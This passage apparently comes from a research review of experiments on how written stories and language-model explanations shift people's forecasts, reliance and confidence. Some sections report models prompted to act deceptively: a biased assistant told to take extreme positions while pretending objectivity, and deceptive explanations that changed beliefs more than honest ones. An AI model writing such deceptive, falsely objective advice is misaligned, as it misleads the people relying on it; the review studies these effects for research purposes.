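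People's forecasts differed significantly depending on whether the scenario was optimistic or pessimistic and how strongly it was worded. This is fairly direct evidence that a single story can shift readers' forecasts in its direction even when they also see a model's forecast. The model had used only past sales, so a reader who learned about three new competitors from the scenario had relevant information that the model's forecast left out. The shift therefore isn't evidence of a mistake. The experiment also had no group without a scenario, so it can't show whether the optimistic stories, the pessimistic ones or both changed people's forecasts.

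Evidence that scenarios make people overconfident is mixed. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol in which people who received several scenarios were more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. In their own experiment, paired optimistic and pessimistic scenarios made students' forecasts less accurate but had no significant effect on their overconfidence. In their presentation a year later, however, the same three researchers listed that experiment as showing that scenarios reduce overconfidence.

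Scenarios can also change what people choose to do. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, from the research organisation RAND, asked people to use a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. The tool presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the people given scenarios more often picked strategies that would do reasonably well in every future, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. That might well be an improvement for someone managing a fishery that could collapse.

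### What makes an explanation convincing

An explanation can be convincing for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true, such as having few causes. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments in which people tended to think that explanations with fewer causes were both better and more likely to be true. They needed disproportionate evidence before they favoured a more complicated one.

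Suppose an airline pays its staff late and cancels several routes. A cash shortage, which 2% of airlines have, would explain both. A payroll fault could instead explain the late pay, and a pilot shortage the cancelled routes. If each of these two problems independently affects 20% of airlines, 4% have both. The pair is then twice as likely as the cash shortage, but it makes a worse story, and Lombrozo's results suggest that many people would choose the cash shortage as the explanation.

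This is compatible with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that forecasters gave a higher probability to the longer description, because Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes rather than by length. The invasion of Poland gave the forecasters one cause for an event that the shorter description left unexplained, so it made their explanation more complete without making it more complicated.

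People who settled on a simple but unlikely explanation also overestimated how common its cause was. A reader who accepts the cash-shortage story might therefore come to think that cash shortages are frequent among airlines, and apply that false base rate to the next forecast. However, people could overcome their preference for the simple explanation when the information about probability clearly favoured the complicated one. In these experiments, people explained things that had already happened and had all the candidate explanations in front of them.

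Readers also consider who is doing the explaining. Tešić and Hahn showed people claims such as that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Some people also read an explanation, in this case that the healthy had avoided infected people, rats and fleas and mostly stayed at home, and that those with money had fled to the country. In the first of five experiments, with 130 people, average confidence in the claims was 59% without an explanation and 70% with one.

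The explanation about the Black Death mostly describes what a quarantine is and contains hardly any evidence that quarantines ended the plague. That makes an 11-point rise look excessive, though the two groups hadn't read the same facts, so some of the rise may have been justified.

In the largest experiment, 959 people read the claims as part of a dialogue in which the speaker was either an expert or a novice. An explanation raised confidence from 49% to 60% when a novice gave it, but only from 65% to 70% when an expert did. If this carries over to forecasts, a story will raise confidence less when the forecast comes from a forecaster with a proven record than when it comes from an unknown website.

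In the second experiment, an explanation also made the speaker seem more reliable, with average reliability ratings of 45% without one and 58% with one. Inferring reliability from an explanation is sensible with a person, since someone who can explain how the Black Death ended has probably read about it, but the inference is much weaker with a language model that can explain almost any claim, true or false.

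Tešić and Hahn think the speaker's apparent reliability produces much of the rise in confidence. In their second experiment, apparent reliability statistically accounted for about 90% of the effect. But the same 52 people rated both reliability and confidence, and someone who finds a claim convincing may think better of the person who made it. The experiments that varied the speaker's expertise are better evidence that reliability matters, though they can't confirm the 90% figure.

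Knowing the subject can remove part of the effect. In one of the experiments, people rated a speaker who made a claim about how vaccines build immunity as slightly less reliable when the claim came with an explanation. Many people who hadn't read the explanation wrote that the claim matched what they already knew, and they rated the speaker highly for that reason. A specialist in airline finance might likewise judge a forecaster by whether the number seems about right.

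### What readers remember the next day

All of these experiments measured people's beliefs soon after they read the text. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann measured beliefs again a day later. They told people about product reviews, either as a statistic or as a story about a single review. After a day, the effect of the statistics on people's beliefs had faded by 73%, and the effect of the stories by 32%.

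Suppose a reader's estimate of the airline's risk rises by 10 points on Monday because of a base rate, and by another 10 because of a story. If both faded at those rates, the base rate would account for less than 3 points on Tuesday and the story for almost 7. A reader who weighed both properly on Monday would be relying mostly on the story by Tuesday. The comparison is rough, because a customer's review is an anecdote, not a chain of causes leading to a future event. People who use a forecast for an important decision can also look up the number again.

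### Reading against writing

In their experiments, Munnich and colleagues directly compared reading someone else's story with writing one and found hardly any difference. But every participant had also explained a different outcome, which may have removed the effects of both reading and writing.

Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. In the disease study by Sherman and colleagues, imagining easily pictured symptoms raised people's estimates more than reading about them did. This suggests that the mental work matters and that reading a story should have less effect than writing one. But in Koehler and Harvey's experiment with countries, people who were given an answer were more confident in it than those who had come up with it.

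These results are compatible if picturing an outcome makes it seem more real, while choosing which outcome to explain makes people consider the alternatives. Readers may picture the outcome less than writers do, and, like the students who had to explain a Medway win, they don't choose it. They would then have a weaker impression of the outcome than those students, but would be no better at thinking of alternatives.

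The effect sizes aren't comparable enough to show whether reading a story has the same effect as writing one. The 11-point rise in Tešić and Hahn's first experiment is about 0.7 standard deviations, and explaining a convincing football win moved forecasts by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. However, Tešić and Hahn averaged each person's answers to five questions, which reduces the variation between people and makes the effect look larger when measured in standard deviations. Their task was also about history rather than a football match.

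Whether people start with a forecast probably matters more than whether they read or write the story. Students who explained a football win had only their own uncertain estimates, and so did the forecasters in Istanbul who read about Poland. In the experiments by Lawrence and by Önkal and their colleagues, people were given a forecast, and an explanation or scenario led them to stay closer to it. Those forecasts were quantities such as next week's sales, which a story can support directly. None of these experiments gave readers a probability such as 30%, which would mean that the event in the story will probably not happen.

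## What do explanations written by language models do to human judgement?

In most experiments with machine-written explanations, people see a machine's answer to a question and give their own, such as whether a student will pass, a mole is cancerous, or a proposal should go through to the next round. People who also read an explanation tend to agree with the machine more often, including when it is wrong. Whether the explanation helps or hurts them depends mostly on how often the machine is right. In none of these experiments did people estimate the probability of a future event, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

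### Arguments that add no facts

Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used questions that almost anyone can answer, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. They drew the questions from two collections used to test AI systems, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. For each of 100 questions, they took the accepted answer ("bedroom" in this example) and one wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote an argument that each answer was plausible and another that it was implausible. Its argument for "bedroom" was that the room is private and a person can use a radio or phone there, and its argument against was that people in many households share bedrooms.

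People saw an answer with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both, and rated how likely the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), where 3 meant "plausible" and 4 meant "likely". This produced 3,000 ratings. The ratings for answers shown without an argument came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

Readers changed their ratings even though the arguments contained no new information. Everyone knows that bedrooms are private and that some are shared, so a sensible reader has little reason to change a rating, except perhaps after being reminded of something they had overlooked.

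| Questions and answer | Rating with no argument | Change with argument for | Change with argument against | Change with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, accepted answer | 4.1 | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social, wrong answer | 2.3 | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| General, accepted answer | 4.4 | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| General, wrong answer | 2.4 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour of wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point, from a little above "technically possible" to just below "plausible". Arguments against an answer lowered the ratings of every kind of answer. Surprisingly, accepted answers seemed less plausible after an argument in their favour.

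Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect speakers to say as much as they need to and no more. If someone argues that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, listeners may conclude that it is at most plausible. The scale may have encouraged this, because "plausible" was only a 3 and the accepted answers started above 4. Read literally, an argument that one of these answers was plausible supported a lower rating. When 17 language models did the same task, their average ratings of accepted answers instead went up after a supporting argument.

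The fall in ratings for accepted answers could also come from the comparison with the earlier study. If the new raters were stricter by a third of a point, accepted answers would seem to fall, and the true effect of supporting arguments on wrong answers would be larger than half a point. Comparing arguments for an answer with arguments against it avoids this problem, because both sets of ratings are new. The gap between them was about 0.9 points for wrong answers in both collections, and for accepted answers it was 1.1 points on the social questions and 0.6 on the general ones. So whether an argument was for or against an answer affected its rating, though the exact size of each shift is less certain. The significance tests also combined accepted and wrong answers, which moved in opposite directions after a supporting argument. On the social questions, the effect of supporting arguments just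 missed significance (p = 0.069).

When people saw both arguments, the change was between those that each argument produced alone. The two arguments roughly cancelled out for wrong answers, which people already doubted, but accepted answers, which they had good reason to believe, lost around 0.7 points.

A 30% forecast that an airline will stop flying is more like the wrong answers, because the reader initially thinks the airline will probably keep flying. If the pattern carries over, a story about the collapse would raise the reader's estimate. Nobody can say by how much, because "plausible" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

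### Agreeing with the machine when it is wrong

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people a task closer to forecasting. Half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people in census data earned more than a certain amount. Each person judged 20 cases. For each case, they saw a table of facts, such as a student's age, weekly hours of study and absences, and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw only this, while the other three also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

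This is close to the comparison called for in the first section, because everyone had the same facts and the explanations added only interpretation. Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Neutral explanations did increase reliance compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with persuasive explanations was less certain (p just under 0.09). Reliance was, if anything, lower with extremely persuasive explanations than with persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. They also took longer to answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

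People followed GPT-4o's fairly good advice more often when it came with explanations, but they did no better. An unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues may explain why. Explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions by as much as with right ones, and sometimes by more. This suggests that people became less discerning, though an unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one.

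With only two possible answers, some arithmetic connects these results. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, then

change in accuracy = *a* × (rise in agreement when it is right) − (1 − *a*) × (rise in agreement when it is wrong).

GPT-4o was right in about 70% of these cases. If an explanation raised agreement with both GPT-4o's right and wrong predictions by 5 points, accuracy would go up by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. The gains and losses would cancel only if agreement with wrong predictions rose more than twice as much as agreement with right ones. The experiment could easily have missed a 2-point gain, so the unchanged accuracy is compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

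Participants also found out after every answer whether they had been right. Someone reading a forecast about an airline usually waits months to find out, and then learns about only one case. Without regular feedback, people might rely on explanations more, or they might be more suspicious of a machine whose record they can't see.

A larger experiment found the same increase in both kinds of agreement, and its reported figures are enough to calculate how much of the increase came from the explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI system was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only the system's diagnosis and confidence level.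 Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, photographs of similar cases, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images.

People were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with the AI. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
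|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Xu and colleagues found that the written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the plain diagnosis was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

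These figures are more favourable to the explanations than that description suggests. With a written explanation, agreement rose by 13.4 points for right diagnoses and by 21.1 points for wrong ones, so the gap between the two shrank by 7.7 points, compared with 6.0 points for the plain diagnosis. Most of the lost discernment therefore came from seeing a diagnosis at all, and the explanation mainly added reliance. That extra reliance helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. By the formula above, the written explanation would do better than the plain diagnosis whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, provided people reacted to it in the same way.

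The type of error matters as well as average accuracy, because mistaking a melanoma for a mole can be fatal, while the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary appointment. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles.

Xu and colleagues produced their explanations much as some forecasting systems do when they write a rationale after settling on a number. One model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V pointed to features that were only partly present or hard to see, but it rarely invented symptoms. When the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which is also true of many harmless moles. As in Koehler's account of explanation, a writer who assumes that the mole is a melanoma will find features that fit, and the reader sees only those features.

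Xu and colleagues suggest that a reader told about an irregular border may then see one in the photograph. Heat maps and examples of similar cases leave more of the interpretation to the reader, which might explain why people followed them less. Readers also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. When the AI was right, written explanations had the clearest advantage over the other two formats where dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

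In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. But they relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources presumably reduce reliance on wrong answers only if they are genuine and the reader looks at them, so the false AP links on Polymarket would not help.

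In a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or no explanation did. A deceptive writer can choose whatever claim is most convincing because it isn't limited to the facts. In the other experiments in this section, the model was either defending its own answer or arguing for a side the researchers had chosen.

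### When nobody can look up the answer

Many decisions, unlike a melanoma diagnosis, can't be checked with a laboratory test. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied one such decision, the screening of applications to MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises and receives far more applications than its staff can read carefully. In 2024, 228 people screened 48 real proposals for making health care fairer. Of these people, 72 were staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates.

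Each screener worked in two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and a short written rationale. They could read the full application in every condition and had two and a half minutes for each proposal.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| When it recommended rejection | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
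| When it recommended acceptance | 78% | 88% | 88% |

As in the skin study, the recommendation had much more effect than the reasons. It raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the reasons added only 2. But the effect of the reasons depended on the type of judgement. Three of MIT Solve's five criteria are factual, such as whether the applicant has at least a prototype. The other two are matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Seeing GPT-4's reasons made no significant difference when it recommended rejection on factual grounds, but made screeners follow it 12 percentage points more often when it did so on grounds of opinion.

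That is understandable, since a screener can check the application for a prototype but can't look up whether a proposal is good enough. A 30% forecast is more like the judgement about whether a proposal is good enough, because a reader can check whether the airline's loan is real but not whether the loan and everything else add up to 30%. So reasons may influence readers of forecasts more than the 2-point average suggests.

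In a later account, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that screeners with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without, but that reading the reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the research, which reports that the reasons led screeners to reject substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance, and that screeners overruled GPT-4 less often when it was wrong.

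The standard here is the panel's opinion, and panels can also be wrong about unusual ideas. The recommendations were also designed to lean towards rejection. GPT-4 gave each proposal a percentage for each criterion, and Lane and colleagues counted anything below 75% as a failure, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 proposals. With a lower threshold, screeners' tendency to go along with its reasons might have led them to accept too many proposals instead.

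Screeners who looked harder may have been less compliant. Those who clicked around more before deciding were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual grounds, especially when they could read the reasons. But perhaps they clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted support for their own view.

### Does expertise protect readers?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians saw photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong AI suggestions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they resisted the suggestions.

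The accuracy figures don't fully support this conclusion. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so a wrong suggestion could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another scores zero both times, the same as one who ignores the AI and keeps a wrong diagnosis. The lay people started at about 70%, so bad advice could lower their measured accuracy much more.

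Better evidence that expertise matters comes from 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Both groups did the same task, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. The explanations were also less useful to the physicians. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the plain diagnosis and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, though a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

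Lay people who were never right when the AI was wrong had also been less accurate on their own than the other lay people (65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But part of the difference follows from how the group was defined. The AI was wrong about only two photographs per person, and someone who is bad at recognising melanomas is more likely to get both wrong even without the AI's advice.

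Lane and colleagues found no such protection, because the reasons affected experts and non-experts about equally. Their experts were people connected with MIT Solve, who may not have known much about health care. Even someone who has screened hundreds of proposals has no equivalent of a symptom to check when deciding whether one deserves a reviewer's time. The ratings that Palta and colleagues collected also show that familiarity with a subject isn't enough protection, since a short argument lowered people's ratings by a point even when the subject was bedrooms, which everyone knows well.

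Physicians may resist a bad explanation because they can compare it with their own diagnosis. If so, an analyst who has already put an airline's chance of collapse at 25% should be harder to sway than one who knows the industry equally well but hasn't yet thought about that airline.

### How sure people become

Explanations can also change how certain people are. Marusich and colleagues cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who compared how confident a language model was in its answers with how confident people were that those answers were right. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when its answers came with an explanation. Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

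If that applies to forecasts, a reader might trust a 30% forecast more because four paragraphs follow it instead of one. But Palta and colleagues found that the length of an argument had almost nothing to do with how far it moved people's ratings, and in the share-price experiment by Gönül and colleagues, longer explanations made no significant difference to how often people changed a forecast. Steyvers and colleagues instead asked how much people trusted an answer. Length may affect trust most, since a long answer can suggest more knowledge.

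The other experiments compared people's confidence with their accuracy. Marusich and colleagues found no evidence that explanations changed how well the two matched when people predicted exam results and incomes. In the skin study, however, written explanations made lay people's confidence a worse guide to who was right when the AI was wrong.

Without AI, the physicians' confidence was barely related to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations the correlation rose to 0.49, and some of the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians read the explanations warily and so thought harder about each case. The comparison was with no AI at all, so part of the improvement might come from having an AI diagnosis to agree or disagree with. Still, an explanation can evidently help someone with relevant knowledge judge when to be sure, even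 if it doesn't help them find the right answer.

One experiment on confidence used numerical forecasts, but its readers were language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge how large the error would be in each of a forecasting model's predictions of a French household's weekly electricity use. Given the data behind the forecast and the forecasting model's past performance, the readers chose the right size category 41.7% of the time. When they were also given a written explanation, they were right 39.2% of the time, and their average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Neither difference was significant. In another test, Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model unusual data that made its forecasts unreliable, and explanations made the readers less likely to notice the problem.

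Lukassen and colleagues used language models to stand in for readers without technical training. That is risky, because Palta and colleagues found that people and language models reacted in opposite ways to an argument for something obvious. The design would be worth repeating with people, who could judge whether a forecast is reliable without having to call it right or wrong.

### What yes-or-no answers leave out

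The experiments covered the four harms from the first section very unevenly.

| Harm | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted probability | Palta and colleagues | Supporting arguments raised doubtful answers by nearly half a point out of five; opposing arguments lowered all answers |
| Excess confidence | Xu and colleagues; Marusich and colleagues; Steyvers and colleagues | People overestimated the machine's accuracy; confidence matched accuracy less well for lay people when the AI was wrong, better for physicians, and about as well as before for exam results and incomes |
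| Fewer alternatives | None | The physicians listed up to three diagnoses, but the analysis scored the lists for accuracy, not variety |
| Lost discernment | Marusich and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Lane and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | More agreement with wrong advice as well as right advice, usually with little or no gain over advice without reasons |

The experiments with human readers also used old language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4V from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to newer models and got similar texts, so they expect people would react in much the same way, but they compared only the texts and the accuracy of the predictions.

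Newer models could make written explanations more helpful or more harmful. If an AI system diagnosed 95% of the photographs in the skin study correctly, and people reacted as they did before, its written explanations would raise their accuracy by almost 12 points, compared with about 7 for the plain diagnosis. But readers who see a mistake only once in twenty cases get little practice at spotting one, and a model that writes better may make its mistakes sound more reasonable.

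Most of these experiments recorded only a choice between answers, which is their main limitation for judging forecasts and one that better models would not fix. Suppose that a story about the loan and the fuel bill raises a reader's estimate of the chance that the airline will stop flying from 30% to 46%. Asked whether it will stop flying, the reader says no both before and after reading the story, so the experiment records no effect. If another reader's estimate rises only from 49% to 51%, the experiment records a complete reversal.

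Counting how often people agree with a machine also can't show whether they trust its forecast or are swayed by its story. In the skin study, the forecast and the story would both lead people towards the same diagnosis, but the two can conflict when the forecast is 30%.

In Lane and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave a percentage and reasons for every criterion, but the 75% threshold turned both a 70% and a 20% into a recommendation to reject. The researchers could have measured how far the reasons moved people's estimates away from GPT-4's by showing some screeners the percentages alone and others the percentages with the reasons, then asking everyone for a percentage of their own.

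## What happens to people's forecasts when a language model advises them?

In the main experiment on this question, people forecast more accurately with a language model's help, even when the model had instructions to be biased and overconfident. This is some evidence against the view that machine-written reasoning simply misleads people. But the model also gave them numbers, facts and conversation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

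### A good adviser and a bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023. They left out those who failed an attention check or never used their assistant, which left 991. Everyone forecast six quantities for the end of that year, more than five weeks away, and had to consult a chatbot at least once. Each person had one of three:

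- The "superforecasting" assistant was GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to start from base rates, weigh the evidence for and against, and give a range.
- The biased assistant was the same model with instructions to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and make only the strongest case for its view, all while pretending to be objective.
- The control assistant was DaVinci-003, a much weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts at all.

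Schoenegger and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, but it used models from 2023. GPT-4-Turbo was two weeks old at the time of the study, with no internet access and no training data on events after April 2023. AI forecasters are now far more accurate.

The researchers measured the gap between each forecast and the true figure, then divided it by the control group's standard deviation so that they could average across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

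The researchers also asked both assistants to make forecasts on their own. The biased assistant's forecasts were further from the truth on all six questions.

| Question | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | People's error: control | With superforecasting assistant | With biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
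| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights on 31 December | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles to the dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

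### The bitcoin question

The third question, on bitcoin's hash rate, is an outlier. The hash rate is the enormous number of calculations that bitcoin's network performs per second. Many people seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin in dollars, so their answers were far too low. With the biased assistant, the median answer was about 100,000 times higher, and people were less than half as likely to give a number that could have been the price. The assistant's exaggeration helped here because nearly everyone else had guessed much too low.

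Without the bitcoin question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference (p = 0.024) and one that would be expected from the assistants' own forecasts. However, Schoenegger and colleagues left the question out only after seeing the data, so which assistant was better depends on an unplanned choice. The biased assistant beats the control with or without the question. They had also planned to trim extreme answers in the control group alone, but did so in every group because a few such answers would otherwise have dominated the averages.

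### Why bad advice might still help

Answers to the question about flights suggest a reason. In the control group, errors on it averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 1.00. Errors can't be negative, so most people must have been fairly close while a few were very wrong. An assistant whose forecast is 46% too high is inaccurate, but it can still improve the forecast of someone who would otherwise have been wrong by a factor of ten.

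The medians, which wild guesses hardly affect, fit this explanation. Without the bitcoin question, Schoenegger and colleagues' median-based error was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. So the biased assistant seems to have lowered the average error by preventing wild guesses, while making the typical forecast worse. With the bitcoin question included, the biased assistant again has the lowest error, at 0.41 against 0.55 for the control group, and Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about medians.

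If this is what happened, the benefit may not carry over to probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about airlines can't overestimate a 30% risk by a factor of ten. They might say 50%, which makes their expected Brier score 0.04 higher than if they had said 30%. An adviser can reduce their score by only that much, but one who talks them up to 90% increases the gap to 0.36.

### Numbers, facts and conversation together

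The biased assistant was similar to the hired arguer in the first section, but the people who talked to it did no worse on average than the control group. They also did not simply copy it. On the share index and the flights, they were more accurate than people with the better assistant, even though the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a causal story, because the assistants also differed from the control in that they came from a more capable model, had more knowledge, gave numerical forecasts and could discuss uncertainty. An assistant that replied only "about 100,000 flights" might have helped just as much. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also notes that the study doesn't establish the mechanism. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that talking through numbers with a capable model made people think harder,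 but they had no group that received the numbers without the conversation. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out that all three assistants made people forecast worse than they would have alone, though they think this unlikely.

People did give probabilities for three events, such as an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more before the end of the year, but this was a test of skill before the main task. Skill made no significant difference to how much the assistants helped.

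*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) used probability forecasts and Brier scores. Seventy-eight people in Berkeley worked in teams of three, and 14 of the 26 teams had a language model. The paper concludes that what people bring to the task predicts their accuracy with a model better than the model's test scores do. It also sorts people by whether they adopted the model's answer, used it to check a guess, or reasoned back and forth with it. People settled into these styles on their own, so a difference in accuracy wouldn't show that the style caused it. Another 30 people had a model that withheld answers. Comparing them with people whose model gave answers comes closer to separating the effect of the model's number from the effect of the conversation, although 30 is a small group.

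### Do people discount a machine's forecast?

If people distrust forecasts because a machine made them, they might resist the story as well as the number. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 American investors to test whether people have this distrust. Participants could win €50 for accurately forecasting the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

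In the first experiment, 1,800 people gave their own forecast, which averaged 8.3%. They then read a forecast of 5%, with one sentence saying that the economy would probably grow modestly and avoid a recession. The wording of the forecast came from a Goldman Sachs report. Some people learned that the bank's analysts had made the forecast, others that the analysts had used AI tools, and others that an AI model had made it.

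Investors closed about 52% of the gap between their own forecast and the analysts' forecast of 5%, compared with about 47% when the analysts had used AI. For someone who started at 8.3%, the difference is less than 0.2 percentage points, and it was only borderline significant after controlling for people's other characteristics. When the AI model had made the forecast alone, the difference was even smaller and could easily be due to chance. People rated the AI model's forecast as less credible, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but that version also left out the name Goldman Sachs, which may account for some of the lost credibility.

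So investors discounted the machine's advice a little but still moved about halfway towards its number. Other evidence suggests that people may not always treat a machine differently from a person. In a preregistered experiment with 900 people, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025, *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*) found that participants reacted to streaks of right and wrong predictions in much the same way whether an AI system or a person had made them.

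A short description of the method had a larger effect than the source. In their last experiment, Stradi and Verdickt told everyone that an AI model had made the 5% forecast, and people closed about 38% of the gap. When the text added that the model used ordinary least squares, a basic statistical method, they closed about 57%. The added text did not explain why shares should rise by 5%. Naming deep learning had no such effect, although Stradi and Verdickt note that the method usually forecasts returns better.

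### When reasons move people past the forecast

Part of Stradi and Verdickt's first experiment comes close to the comparison this report needs. Later in the survey, they reminded 600 of the investors of the 5% forecast. A third saw only the reminder. Another third also read that company profits should rise by 5% and that share prices should stay at about the same multiple of profits. The rest read all of this and also saw a graph of profits.

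If profits rise by 5% and the multiple stays the same, share prices also rise by 5%. The additions therefore explained the forecast but gave no reason to expect more than 5%. Yet people who read them were more likely to raise their estimates than people who saw only the reminder, and the graph strengthened the effect. Stradi and Verdickt's figures imply that the average estimate was still about 6%, so raising it moved the average investor further from the forecast. This looks like the case in the first section, where a reader hears 30%, finds the reasons convincing and estimates 46%.

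This is only a hint, because people reported whether their estimate would get better or worse instead of giving a new number. Anyone whose estimate was below 5% would have moved towards the forecast by raising it. The effects were no longer significant in a fuller analysis that also allowed the response to differ by source. The forecast was of a return, not a probability, and the reasons were two figures without a causal story or any text written by a language model. Investors who had expected profits to fall would also have learned something from those figures.

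### Explained forecasts of sales

Two experiments on sales forecasts compare a machine's number alone with the same kind of number and an explanation. Neither uses a written story.

In the first, from 2022, Fahse showed every group a machine-learning model's predictions and gave all but the control group examples as explanations. Factual examples, which show how the model handled similar cases, significantly improved people's decisions, but counterfactual examples, which show what would have changed the prediction, did not. A similar past case is closer to a base rate than to a story, so the result gives some reason to think that rationales reporting what happened before could help.

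The other experiment, registered at Ulm University, is Röder and Seiter's *The Impact of Explanatory Strategies on Employee Trust in Algorithmic Forecasts* (2025). Participants play a shop manager who forecasts next month's sales, sees an AI forecast, and then sets a sales target. They can pay for a supervisor's advice before settling on the target. One group sees only the AI forecast, a second also learns which inputs mattered most, and a third learns what would have changed the forecast.

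The original plan had no group that received the forecast alone. Röder and Seiter added one on 11 March 2025, the day the trial was due to start, and raised the planned number of participants from 200 to 540. They had predicted that explanations would make people ask for less advice, but they also replaced this with two opposing hypotheses, that people would ask for less and that they would ask for more. The main outcome is whether people consult the supervisor, but the researchers also planned to measure how much weight people give the AI forecast, which is more relevant here. In April 2026 the registry listed no results, and a web search found no paper.

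### Language models as readers

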